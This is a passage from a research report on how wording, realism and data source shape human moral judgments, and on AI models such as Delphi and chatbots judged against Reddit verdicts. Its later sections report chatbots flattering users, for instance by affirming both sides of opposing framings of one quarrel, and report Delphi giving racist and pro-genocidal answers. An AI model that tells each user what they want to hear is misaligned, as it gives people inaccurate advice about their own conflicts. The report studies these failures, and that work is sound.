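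On a nine-point scale, average agreement was 5.81 for "wrong" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". Adding "morally" lowered the average slightly, from 5.76 to 5.57. The drop was concentrated in two scenarios about disgusting eating habits, where agreement fell from 4.09 to 3.37. The order of the questions mattered more for the trolley problems. Average disapproval across three versions was 3.73 when people began with the switch and 4.90 when they ended with it.

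O'Hara and colleagues conclude that researchers can compare studies that use different words, because the effects of wording were small and did not move the averages across the midpoint of the scale. But if a model learns from the ratings themselves, even small shifts change its labels, and a dataset that combines surveys with different wordings would contain differences that come from the wording rather than the cases.

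### Asking for facts or for a judgment

The differences are larger when one question asks for a fact and the other for a judgment. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four sets of rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each set prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in the meal policy. For each set, the team collected 2,000 photographs or comments and recruited people on Mechanical Turk to label them.

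One group of labellers saw only the features and said whether each was present. The researchers counted a violation if a labeller marked any of the three features. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then chose the features that justified their answer. Each group had 20 labellers per item. Logically, the two methods should give the same result.

The first method produced more violations than the second in all four settings. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The two methods gave significantly different results for 37.8 percent of the individual meals, but for only 3.5 percent of the comments. Chance alone could produce the 3.5 percent, since a test at the usual threshold can flag up to 5 percent of items when nothing differs, so the evidence that the methods differ for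 comments comes from the averages.

Part of the gap could come from how the researchers combined the answers. If a labeller wrongly marks each feature 5 percent of the time, about 14 percent of harmless items will get at least one mark and count as violations. But this can't explain the whole gap, because people judging violations also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. The gap remained when they told the first group what the features were for, such as deciding whether clothes suited an office. In checks on part of the data, the results didn't differ significantly between asking about breaking the rule and asking about complying with it, or between asking for the judgment before the features and asking for it after. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because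 a false accusation could harm someone in a way that a mistaken description would not.

The team then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgments of new items. In all four settings, models trained on the feature labels were less accurate and wrongly found violations more often. The average loss of accuracy was about the same as from corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels, or from discarding at least half of the data.

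The test assumes that direct judgments are correct. One could object that the feature labels follow from the rule as written, while people who judge directly are too lenient. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which procedure is right in principle, and note that juries usually give a verdict without first reporting the facts they found. But if a developer wants a model to judge as people do, the labels should come from people who were asked to judge.

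A developer could easily make the same mistake with forum posts. Only 43 percent of the forum's verdicts on posts that Yudkin and colleagues classed as deliberate dishonesty condemned the writer, so labeling every such post as wrong would conflict with most of those verdicts.

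## Experiments that compare imagined and real moral choices

Social desirability bias is hard to detect from survey answers alone, but some researchers have put one group into a moral dilemma with real money, meals or electric shocks apparently at stake, and asked another group to imagine it. People's stated preferences are what they say they would choose or approve, and their revealed preferences are what their actual choices imply. In these experiments the two often differ, but not always in the same direction.

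### Money or someone else's pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each participant a £20 note. On each of 20 trials, the participant could pay up to £1 to weaken an electric shock that another person was about to receive. Paying £1 cancelled the shock, and paying nothing left it at full strength. At the end, the participant pressed a button that multiplied the remaining money by a random number from one to ten, so someone who kept all £20 could leave with up to £200.

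To make this convincing, the researchers had participants meet the other person, feel a mild sample shock themselves, and, after each decision, watch the person's hand on what appeared to be a live video link. The other person actually worked for the researchers, and the video showed shocks recorded in an earlier session. The team excluded four people who doubted the set-up, which left 20 who made the real choice. Another 26 read a short description and said what they would do.

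People who thought the shocks were happening kept £12.52 on average, while those who imagined the situation kept £1.53. Everyone in the real version kept at least some of the money, compared with 7 percent in the imagined one. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74 percent predicted that participants would keep less when the shocks were real.

The contrast between 100 and 7 percent exaggerates the gap, because the two groups answered in different ways. In the real version, someone who paid the full pound 19 times and 90 pence once would count as having kept money. The written version asked a single question, whether to spend the £20 to stop the shocks or keep it, and people seem to have treated it as all or nothing. The average and spread of their answers are almost exactly what would result if two of the 26 kept the whole £20 and the other 24 kept none. The real group had also signed up for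 a study of economic decisions, while the imagined group pictured a psychology experiment. FeldmanHall and colleagues doubt that this could explain such a large difference.

Their second study helps to explain the gap. They kept the money and the shocks imaginary but added detail in three steps:

- 63 people read a longer description.
- 18 people worked through the 20 trials on a computer.
- 15 people did everything the real group had done, including meeting the other person and feeling the sample shock, but had no money and saw a blank screen instead of the video.

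The amount people said they would keep rose with each step. In the fullest version, it did not differ significantly from the amount people kept in the real one, but the groups were so small that the comparison could have missed a difference of about £3 in either direction.

People's answers therefore seem to have depended more on how much of the situation they experienced beforehand than on whether the stakes were real. FeldmanHall and colleagues think that people given a bare description have to imagine the scene for themselves and then fall back on the rule against hurting others. The change of format may also have contributed, since 20 trials let people keep a little money at a time. The loan vignette is about as bare as the shortest description in this experiment.

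### Losing a meal instead of a life

FeldmanHall's participants profited from the harm they allowed, whereas the person choosing in a trolley problem usually gains nothing. Researchers can study real choices of this second kind by keeping the structure of the trolley problem and replacing the deaths with smaller losses.

In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) describe their experiment comparing imagined and real choices about meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage. Five children were about to lose a meal, and participants could click a switch so that one other child would lose a meal instead. Among participants who only imagined the choice, 91 percent of the British and 73 percent of the Chinese predicted that they would click. When the meals were real, 80 percent of the British and 49 percent of the Chinese clicked.

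In a later experiment with the same set-up, the team asked for moral judgments as well as actions. Some participants could save the five meals only by dragging a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat, to mimic the footbridge problem. Significantly fewer people judged this permissible than judged using the switch permissible, but the researchers found no significant difference in how many people acted. A feature that changes people's judgments may therefore have little effect on their conduct. Still, what people did was somewhat related to how right they rated the act.

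### A choice about mice

The experiment with mice mentioned at the start of this report involved pain instead of lost meals. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, showed students, one at a time in a laboratory, two cages connected to a shock machine. One cage held five mice and the other one. After 20 seconds, a very painful but non-lethal shock would go to the five mice, unless the student pressed a button that sent it to the single mouse. The researchers recruited 208 students for this version, and 192 of them made a choice. Another 83 read a description and said whether they would press the button. No mouse received a shock.

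As in the £20 experiment, people were more willing to cause harm when they thought it was real (84 percent, compared with 66 percent when it was imagined). But here, causing harm spared other animals and earned the student no money.

| Choice | Imagined | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Keep some money while another person gets shocks | 7% | 100% |
| Take one child's meal to save five (British participants) | 91% | 80% |
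| Take one child's meal to save five (Chinese participants) | 73% | 49% |
| Shock one mouse to spare five | 66% | 84% |

Real stakes made people more willing to sacrifice the one mouse but less willing to sacrifice the one child's meal, so a developer who knew only the survey answers could not correct them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. A majority label would be the same for both versions of the mouse experiment, because most people favoured pressing the button in each. Among the Chinese participants, however, a clear majority for clicking the switch became an even split when the stakes were real.

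In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) suggest that the results might differ because the experiments involved different kinds of harm. Their own participants faced live animals that seemed about to suffer. Participants in the other experiment took meals away from children in an orphanage on another continent, who would not notice for weeks. The study itself had provided those meals, so the orphanage ended up with more than before whatever participants chose. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by varying only the kind of harm, and the two experiments also differed in who took part.

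### Do the same people act as they said?

The percentages in the table compare groups, so they do not show whether the people who approve of a sacrifice in a hypothetical dilemma are the ones who later carry one out. To test this, Bostyn and colleagues asked all their participants to rate ten standard sacrificial dilemmas on a five-point scale. The students who faced the real mice gave their ratings one to two weeks beforehand.

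Each extra point of average approval for the sacrifices multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 among students who imagined the mice and by 1.35 among those who faced real mice. The second figure was not significantly different from 1, which would mean no relationship. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that research on hypothetical dilemmas has "little predictive value for actual behavior". But students who had approved more of the sacrifices felt less doubt and discomfort about their real decision, and those of them who pressed the button did so sooner.

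Several psychologists published objections, starting with the statistics. The estimate of 1.35 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7, which is consistent with no relationship but also with 2.14. Two results don't necessarily differ just because only one is significant. A reanalysis tested the difference directly and found it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets accept the point and add that their study was too small for this test, with less than a 50 percent chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference.

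They also warn against concluding that the two relationships are equally strong. Suppose a company tests a cancer drug on many patients and finds no effect, then adds data from a few patients who had successful radiotherapy. The combined data might show that treatment works, with no significant difference between the drug and radiotherapy. The company could hardly claim from this that its drug works as well as radiotherapy.

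Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, questioned how the team had used the ratings. Participants had rated both options in each dilemma, sacrificing the one to save the group and doing nothing. Because the mouse experiment forced a choice between two options, Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other. Each point of this difference multiplied the odds of pressing the real button by 1.56, a result just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .077). Bostyn and Roets replied that subtraction discards information, because people who find both options acceptable get the same near-zero score as people who find both appalling. This is a reasonable objection to the score, but it does not establish the original claim, because a result this close to the threshold is poor evidence that no relationship exists.

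### What the real choice was measuring

Colman and colleagues objected on different grounds that the mouse experimenters never asked participants whether pressing the button was right. The experimenters compared participants' ratings of how acceptable various sacrifices were with what participants did in another situation. Someone might redirect the shock despite thinking it wrong, or fail to redirect it despite thinking it right. To show a gap between judgment and behaviour, the experimenters would have had to ask for moral judgments of the mouse dilemma itself, in both versions.

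Colman and colleagues also object to the deception. Students who know about famous experiments with fake shocks may not believe a new one, and the researchers may not notice. When asked afterwards, the students in the mouse experiment were on average 55 percent sure that no shock would come, so a typical participant made the "real" choice thinking the shock would probably not happen. Yet most reported feeling very uncomfortable, and leaving out the most sceptical participants did not change the results. Bostyn and Roets point out that an experiment with genuine shocks would have met the same disbelief, because people have to choose before they find out whether the shock is real.

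Plunkett and Greene also object more broadly that predicting behaviour is the wrong test of trolley problems. Researchers use them mainly to study why the same person approves of diverting the trolley but not of pushing a man in front of it. If everybody gave the same pair of answers, researchers couldn't use them to predict how individuals differ, but could still learn something about how moral thinking works. Plunkett and Greene compare the criticism to complaining that an optical illusion doesn't measure how well someone sees.

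Plunkett and Greene's argument is a good defence of trolley problems in psychology, but it is little help to someone who wants to use the answers as labels. A developer who trains a model to divert the trolley because most people approve is using the answers as a substitute for a real decision, which Plunkett and Greene say is not what the dilemmas are best for. Bostyn and Roets agree that the dilemmas remain useful even where they fail to predict behaviour, partly because people's answers affect how others judge their character.

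### Shocks to people

Later experiments found a clearer link between what people say and what they do. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 794 participants that used real, though minor, electric shocks. Two people working with the researchers were about to receive a painful shock, and the participant could redirect it to a third. In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn explains that participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas two weeks before, including one about a general deciding whether to bomb a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten.

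This time the hypothetical answers did predict real choices. The relationship was moderate according to the research article but "only very modest" according to Bostyn's own essay, so the answers are of limited help in predicting what a particular person will do. The researchers also varied how physically close participants were to the person they might shock and whether the people at risk were men or women. Neither had a significant effect on participants' choices.

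Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again, with the same people in the same chairs. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn reports that the first decision did not help predict the second, which is possible even though two thirds of participants repeated their choice. For example, if 79 percent chose one option in the first round and 79 percent chose it in the second, regardless of their earlier choice, about 33 percent (2 × 0.79 × 0.21) would switch.

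Participants also gave reasons beyond the usual two, that it is better for one person to suffer than two and that one should never actively cause harm. Some thought pain was easier to bear in company, so the person suffering alone was worse off. Others did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim and left the outcome to fate.

Participants switched after the situation had changed, because one side had already suffered. In the kidney surveys, most changed answers came from people who wavered when they faced an identical question again. A dataset that attaches one label to "redirect the shock from two people to one" leaves out who had already suffered, which determined many participants' choices. Forum posts are better at including such history. The woman who refused her brother a loan, for example, would probably mention that he never repaid the last one.

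### Answers from five years earlier

*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) tested whether hypothetical answers predict real choices over a much longer period. The participants were 301 people who had answered six life-and-death trolley questions online four to five years before. This time, the tracks held bags of money, each representing another participant's one-dollar bonus. In each of 15 scenarios, with different numbers of bags on the two tracks, participants could pull a lever to divert the trolley or do nothing. One randomly drawn scenario determined who lost a bonus. The person choosing always kept their own bonus.

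Dickinson classed people as utilitarian if they chose the smaller loss every time the numbers differed. People who were utilitarian in the old trolley questions were 13 percentage points more likely to be utilitarian with real money, after he accounted for characteristics such as age and sex. In the six scenarios most like a trolley problem, where both tracks had bags but in unequal numbers, the difference was only 7 points and fell just short of statistical significance, even by a lenient test.

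He also looked at people who did nothing when pulling the lever would have reduced the loss. Those who had chosen this way years earlier were 18 percentage points more likely to do so again. But only about 14 of the 301 did so in the new experiment, so the result depends on a few people.

One of his exploratory findings suggests that imagined and real choices depend on somewhat different things. Participants had taken a test of cognitive reflection, in which the obvious answers are wrong. People with high scores were less likely than others to be consistently utilitarian when the choices involved imaginary lives, but more likely when they involved real bonuses. However, the bonuses were only one dollar, so the reversal could equally be due to the size and kind of the loss rather than to whether it was real.

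Weak links are partly to be expected from studies of this kind. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes the evidence on predicting behaviour as "rather mixed", and points out that many studies observed each person's behaviour only once. A single choice depends partly on chance, which weakens any correlation with it. Psychologists use "reliability" for the share of the variation in a measure that reflects lasting differences between people, and the effect of chance follows a simple formula:

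observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the survey × reliability of the behaviour)

The ten dilemmas in the mouse study had an estimated reliability of 0.86. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a single button press had a reliability of 0.4 and that the true correlation between attitudes and behaviour was also 0.4. Researchers would then observe a correlation of only about 0.23. They can remedy this by observing each person in several real situations, as Dickinson did, although his were all variations on one task.

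Together, the later studies suggest that people's answers to hypothetical moral choices give some indication of how they act. These answers seem to describe broad tendencies better than they predict what someone will do in a given case.

### More realistic, but still imaginary

Staging real dilemmas is expensive, and ethics boards limit the harm that researchers can cause. A cheaper option is to make imagined cases more lifelike. This brought people's answers close to their real choices in the £20 experiment, but other attempts have had mixed results.

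Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, rewrote the trolley problem as a story about a television game show. A ball rolls towards the tokens of five contestants, who will lose their winnings unless a man called Peter presses a button that sends the ball towards one other contestant. The researchers asked 1,215 people about either this story or the usual train version. They also varied whether Peter was an onlooker or already involved, as a passenger on the train or a contestant in the show.

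People found the game show more believable than the train, by about a point on a seven-point scale. The change of setting also reversed one result. With the train, people thought it more right for a passenger to act than for a passer-by, but with the game show and prizes of £200,000, they thought it more right for an audience member to act than for a contestant.

The pattern from the more believable story did not hold up when the team staged the game in a laboratory, where people judged a decision that someone was really making. People again showed the pattern from the train story when asked what the person ought to do, but they no longer distinguished between onlookers and participants when asked how morally right the act was. The laboratory game involved much smaller sums, which might explain part of the change. Even so, a familiar setting did not guarantee that imagined cases would produce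 the same judgments as real ones.

Forum commenters also judge decisions that somebody has made or is about to make, whereas survey respondents judge invented ones. Gold and colleagues' experiments suggest that this difference alone could change which features of a case affect the verdict, though Reddit commenters still only read a written account.

Topical settings do not necessarily help either, as Carron and colleagues found with their Covid-19 dilemma. Virtual reality seems to have more effect. According to Bostyn and colleagues, people who face a simulated trolley are more willing to sacrifice one person than people who read about it. The difference between imagined and real mice was in the same direction. As in FeldmanHall's second study, answers changed when people saw or felt more of the situation, whereas a more plausible or topical story had less predictable effects. Nobody seems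 to have compared these kinds of realism in a single experiment.

### Two readings of the gap

When people act differently from how they said they would, their survey answers may have misled the researcher. People may not know what they care about until they are in the situation. The experiments with shocks to people support this reading. Many participants who had just watched someone suffer decided that it was another person's turn, a consideration absent from standard trolley questions. They had nothing to gain by switching and gave moral reasons for it.

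It is also possible that the survey was accurate and people failed to live up to their own values. Participants who kept most of the £20 rated themselves as more responsible for the other person's pain than either the experimenter or the person who received the shocks. Probably few of them would argue that £12.52 was worth that pain. A model trained on their choices would learn that hurting a stranger for a modest profit is normal, which is true of that experiment but is not a moral view many people hold.

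Temptation cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the 15 people in the fullest imagined version kept about as much as the real group and had no money to tempt them. They may have predicted their own behavior more honestly or with better information. If so, the added detail made the survey better at predicting conduct, including moral failings, but not a better guide to what people think is right. Whether more realistic questions improve a dataset depends on whether the developer wants to know how people act or what they approve of.

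To narrow down the explanation, researchers could ask participants both what they would do and what would be right, in the imagined and the real version, and ask a week later whether they stand by their choice. If people regret keeping the money, that is some evidence that they fell short of their values. If they defend redirecting the shock, that is some evidence that their earlier answer missed something. But regret can be mistaken, and people are good at defending what they have already done.

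Suppose most people say it is acceptable to refuse a brother a third loan, but most of those whose brother actually calls to ask for one lend him the money. An AI system helping a woman reply to her brother could learn from either fact. It should probably help her refuse if people give in because they cannot bear an awkward conversation, but help her say yes if they give in because the call shows them how desperate he is. The share of people who say refusing is acceptable and the share who lend the money would be the same in either case, so the developer has to decide on other grounds which one the system should learn from.

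## AI models trained and tested on forum and survey judgments

The best-known attempt to train a model on human moral judgments is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Visitors typed in a situation, such as ignoring a phone call from a friend, and Delphi returned a short verdict ("It's rude"). *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, the developers' paper (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), reports over four million queries.

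### What Delphi learned from

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million examples that they compiled from five older datasets:

- Social Chemistry supplied about 1.5 million examples. Crowdworkers read a one-sentence situation and wrote rules of thumb for it, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others".
- Moral Stories supplied 144,000. Crowdworkers wrote short stories in which someone acts morally or immorally.
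- Social Bias Frames supplied 28,000, based on online posts that annotators had checked for prejudice.
- ETHICS supplied 21,000, based on short scenarios with a clear answer.
- *Scruples* supplied its pairs of actions from forum titles.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that all five of Delphi's source datasets drew at least partly on Reddit. The forum "Am I the Asshole" supplied much or all of the material for *Scruples*, Social Chemistry and Moral Stories. But the labels came from paid crowdworkers, who usually judged a sentence or two without the rest of the post. Delphi's results are therefore weak evidence about how well forum verdicts work as training data.

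The figure of 1.7 million also overstates how many judgments people made, because a program turned rules of thumb into further examples. For instance, it changed "it is kind" to "it is rude" and marked the new statement as one people would reject.

The team started with a version of T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google language model, that had already learned to answer common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Norm Bank to classify an action as good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual) and to produce a matching phrase.

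### How accurate Delphi was, and where it failed

Delphi's measured accuracy depends on how its answers are scored. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the team's final account of the project, crowdworkers checked Delphi's answers to 1,000 unseen examples and accepted 92.8 percent. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports an accuracy of 80.4 percent when Delphi had to choose among all three classes, and 94.5 percent when "good" and "discretionary" counted as one. Most of its mistakes in the three-class test were therefore about whether an action was good or merely acceptable.

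GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, scored 60.2 percent on the 1,000 examples, and GPT-4 scored 79.5 percent. Jiang and colleagues took this as evidence that developers need to teach models morality explicitly. But GPT-3 rose to 82.8 percent after seeing 30 examples. So few examples can hardly have taught it much about right and wrong, and more likely showed it how answers in this dataset are worded and graded. Delphi reached 86.9 percent after training on a thousandth of the data.

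The public found weaknesses in Delphi that the test had missed. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi labeled spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents okay but spending $15 billion wasteful. Visitors also easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and the website had a disclaimer within days.

In a more systematic test, Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi 8,094 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 percent of the statements overall and about 6 percent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall figure fell to 0.2 percent. Part of the apparent prejudice may have come from ambiguous wording, since someone could deny that homeless people have a right in practice while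 believing they should have it.

By 2025, the team thought that judgments collected from the public need to be corrected with general principles, and that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" for everyday decisions. They tried two remedies. First, they collected new labels for 78,131 questions visitors had typed into the website, many of them about race, gender or other identities. Training on these labels reduced the share of rights that Delphi rejected from 1.3 to 0.7 percent. Second, they combined Delphi's verdicts with ten written rules such as "do not kill". This improved accuracy by 3.7 percent on morally extreme questions from the website but reduced it by 2.0 percent on the Norm Bank.

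The visitors' questions were useful because they covered subjects that the Norm Bank lacked, such as whether genocide is acceptable for the greater good. Few people ask that on a forum, but some will ask it of an AI system that answers questions from the public.

### Testing general models on forum posts

In more recent studies, researchers give forum posts to general-purpose language models and compare the models' verdicts with the forum's. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave 10,826 posts to seven models released by early 2024. Each model received the full post, chose one of the forum's five codes and explained its choice. The researchers used the verdict of the highest-scoring comment as the forum's answer.

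Percent agreement would be misleading because a program that answered NTA ("not the asshole") to every post would match the forum 76.4 percent of the time. Sachdeva and van Nuenen therefore used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for systematic disagreement. GPT-4 agreed most with the forum, with an alpha of 0.34. Between pairs of models, alpha ranged from −0.64 to 0.33.

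Some of this disagreement probably doesn't reflect different moral views. Llama 2 blamed only the writer in 79 percent of posts, and Mistral answered that nobody or everybody was at fault in 75 percent. Both were small models that may have applied the five codes poorly. But agreement between GPT-4 and Claude Haiku was only 0.27, although each was highly consistent when it judged the same posts again (0.85 and 0.89).

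Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, tested five 2025 models on 847 top-rated posts. They left out contested posts and reduced the verdicts to two, at fault or not. The forum had blamed the writer in 454 of the posts, a much larger share than usual. The first two columns of the table give Li and colleagues' results. The third is calculated from those results, and the last estimates each model's agreement if the forum had blamed 18 percent of the writers, close to the share in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's data.

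| Model | Agreement when the forum blamed the writer | Agreement when it did not | All 847 posts | With 18% blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 68.5% | 87.0% | 77% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.2% | 86.3% | 77% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.8% | 74.8% | 74% | 75% |
| Qwen 3 | 55.9% | 84.7% | 69% | 80% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 50.9% | 89.3% | 69% | 82% |
| A program that never blames the writer | 0% | 100% | 46% | 82% |

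Every model was more likely to excuse a writer the forum had blamed than to blame one the forum had excused, though the difference was tiny for Gemini. In Li and colleagues' study, the majority verdict of the five models excused 36.0 percent of the writers the forum had blamed and blamed 9.9 percent of those it had excused. Not all older models were lenient, however. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study, GPT-3.5 blamed the writer alone in 31 percent of posts, compared with 17 percent for the forum.

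The last two columns show how much a score depends on the mix of cases. Gemini does better than o4-mini on the 847 posts but worse on the forum's usual mix, where o4-mini does no better than a program that excuses everybody. A developer needs the ranking for the target cases, which may not resemble either mix.

Li and colleagues also had the models judge Chinese translations of the posts. Where the forum had blamed the writer, DeepSeek and Qwen agreed over 20 percent less often in Chinese, while Claude hardly changed. DeepSeek also produced the translations, so its shift could come partly from how it translates. Even so, a user's language seems to affect some models' verdicts on the same quarrel.

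### When people disagree

A model can match most majority verdicts and still misrepresent how divided people are. Russo and colleagues tested this with ten models and 1,618 dilemmas that people had posted in the second half of 2024. Each model judged a dilemma as many times as people had, and the researchers compared the model's share of "acceptable" answers with the share among people. If 70 percent of people and 95 percent of a model's answers judged a refusal to lend money acceptable, the gap would be 25 percentage points.

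The best single models, all from OpenAI, had average gaps of 23 to 25 points, and pooling all the models' answers reduced the gap to 22. A program that answered "acceptable" exactly half the time would have done almost as well, with an average gap of about 25 points, because the dilemmas were spread evenly from an even split to full agreement.

Unlike a coin toss, the models came close to human opinion where more than 90 percent of people agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap between the OpenAI models' answers and people's rose to about 34 points. If people are evenly split, a 34-point gap means the model gives the same answer 84 percent of the time, so someone who asked it about such a dilemma would get little sign that half of the commenters disagreed.

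Russo and colleagues also extracted the values that people and models cited in their reasons, and sorted them into 60 types. The ten most common made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions but 35.2 percent of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's. Part of this difference is expected, because thousands of commenters will vary more in what they write than ten models will.

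To reproduce the disagreement, the researchers counted how often people cited each value on a given topic. They then drew many sets of values at those rates and told the model to judge each dilemma according to one set at a time. The average gap fell from 22 to 8 points, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas. Sets based on six broad moral categories brought no improvement, so varying the instructions was not enough. A model can therefore reproduce a community's disagreement fairly well without retraining, if the developer has a record of the reasons people give.

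### The same quarrel, told differently

van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested whether models change their verdicts when only the telling of a story changes. They used another language model to produce 11 altered versions of each of their 2,939 posts, and two people who checked 100 of the altered texts found that all of them preserved the conflict. Four models of 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5) then judged every version.

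| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial edit, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| An added line meant to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| Retold in the first person, without the forum's language | 21.3% |
| Retold in the third person | 27.3% |

For comparison, when the models judged the original post three times, their verdicts differed in 8.3 percent of cases. Trivial edits therefore made no clear difference, but retelling the story did. No human judges saw the altered versions, so the study doesn't show whether people would be more consistent.

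The lines meant to sway the verdict sometimes had the opposite effect. One man had questioned his girlfriend's wish for Earl Grey because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four switched to blaming him.

The instructions also affected the verdicts. On a sample of 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5 percent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format of the prompt affects verdicts more than the way the story is told. Their comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the sample had equal numbers of posts for each of four kinds of verdict. This gave it an unusually large share of ambiguous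 quarrels, on which models' verdicts change most often.

The largest change came when the models received only the post, with no request for a verdict, and another model classified their advice. On the larger sample that included altered posts, the share of answers that blamed only the writer fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent. People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel don't usually supply five codes to choose from, so a score from the structured format may be a poor guide to the advice they get.

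Even unrelated text can shift a model's answers. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral questions. When one option was obviously better, unpleasant passages made a small Llama model about 30 points less likely to choose it. Much of that effect came from adding any text, since across the models unpleasant passages lowered the probability of choosing the better option by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did.

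Shaw and colleagues found that unpleasant passages also made models more likely to call everyday actions from the Norm Bank wrong. On forum posts, the passages shifted verdicts by up to 28 points, but the direction varied across models. The pattern in short, designed cases therefore did not hold for long, natural ones. Three of the four models were small, with three or four billion parameters.

The newest models in these studies date from 2025, and developers have since replaced them. Two problems in interpreting test scores like these also apply to newer models.

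### Agreement or recall

Language models learn from web text, including Reddit. If that text included a test post and its comments, a model may reproduce the verdict from memory instead of judging the post. Suppose a model has memorized the verdicts on 40 percent of the test posts and matches the forum on 65 percent of the rest. It would score 79 percent on the test (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65) but match the forum on only about 65 percent of new posts.

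Sachdeva and van Nuenen tried to avoid testing models on posts from their training data by choosing posts from October 2022 to March 2023, after that data ended, although not every company disclosed its cutoff date. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's later study used posts from early 2025 for the same reason. Li and colleagues' posts go back to 2018 and were among the forum's most popular, so some were probably in the models' training data. Memorized posts would make the models agree with the forum more, so memorization can't explain the models' leniency.

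Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's language. They then asked the same model three times whether the retelling still resembled a forum post, and kept only the 7.2 percent that it never flagged. This removes familiar wording, but a model might still recognise an unusual story, and other models might recognise posts that GPT-4o-mini did not.

Comparing a model's performance on posts from before and after its training data ended would better estimate how much it relies on recall, provided the two sets were equally difficult. Even on new posts, a model trained on thousands of old threads may do well because it has learned what this forum tends to say. It would then be able to predict the forum's verdicts, but its success would not be independent evidence that those verdicts are widely shared.

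### When the forum decides what counts as flattery

Researchers also use forum verdicts to study flattery, the tendency of chatbots to side with whoever is talking to them. The 2025 study of flattering AI, for example, takes the top comment as ground truth and counts a model as flattering the writer if the forum blamed her and the model does not.

That inference assumes the forum was right. If one heavily upvoted comment made YTA the official verdict on the loan post, a model that excused the woman would count as sycophantic, even though it agreed with most of the commenters. Li and colleagues treat the forum's verdicts as majority opinion, not as moral truth. Their results show that models are more lenient than the forum, which could mean that the models are too lenient or that the forum is too harsh.

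Some evidence that models flatter users doesn't depend on who is right in a dispute. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe a study by Cheng and colleagues in which models given opposing framings of forum cases affirmed both sides in nearly half of them. If a model tells a woman that her brother is to blame and tells the brother that she is, at least one answer must be wrong, whatever the forum's verdict.

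Russo and colleagues found something similar when they compared the original posts with the retold ones. They measured the distance between the models' split of opinion and the commenters', where 0 means no difference. For the original posts, the distance was 0.12 when over 90 percent of commenters supported the writer, but more than 0.35 when over 90 percent opposed the writer. For the retold posts, the distances were 0.12 and 0.14. The models could evidently reach the forum's harsh verdicts once the writer's own words were removed, so much of their leniency was probably a response to the writer rather than a different moral view. The retelling may also have removed excuses that deserved some weight, which would make the models harsher for a legitimate reason.

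### Training on one source and testing on the other

The most direct way to compare the two kinds of evidence would be to train one model on forum verdicts and another on survey judgments, then test each on both. If the forum-trained model predicted survey answers about as well as the survey-trained one, a developer could use forum posts for that kind of case and save the cost of a survey.

In one Delphi experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave the model 100 training examples from each task in ETHICS, including tasks about justice, duty and virtue that were not in the Norm Bank. Delphi's accuracy was between 2.5 and 100.9 percent higher, in relative terms, than that of comparison models with the same examples but no Norm Bank training. Training on everyday judgments therefore helped with more theoretical ones. But the Norm Bank's labels came from crowdworkers, so the experiment did not test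 whether forum verdicts transfer to surveys.

A full test would also need the same cases for both models. Otherwise, a forum-trained model might do badly on a survey about hospital beds just because it had learned about loans and weddings, even if commenters and survey respondents would have agreed about every patient.

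## Studies that combine everyday cases with controlled questions

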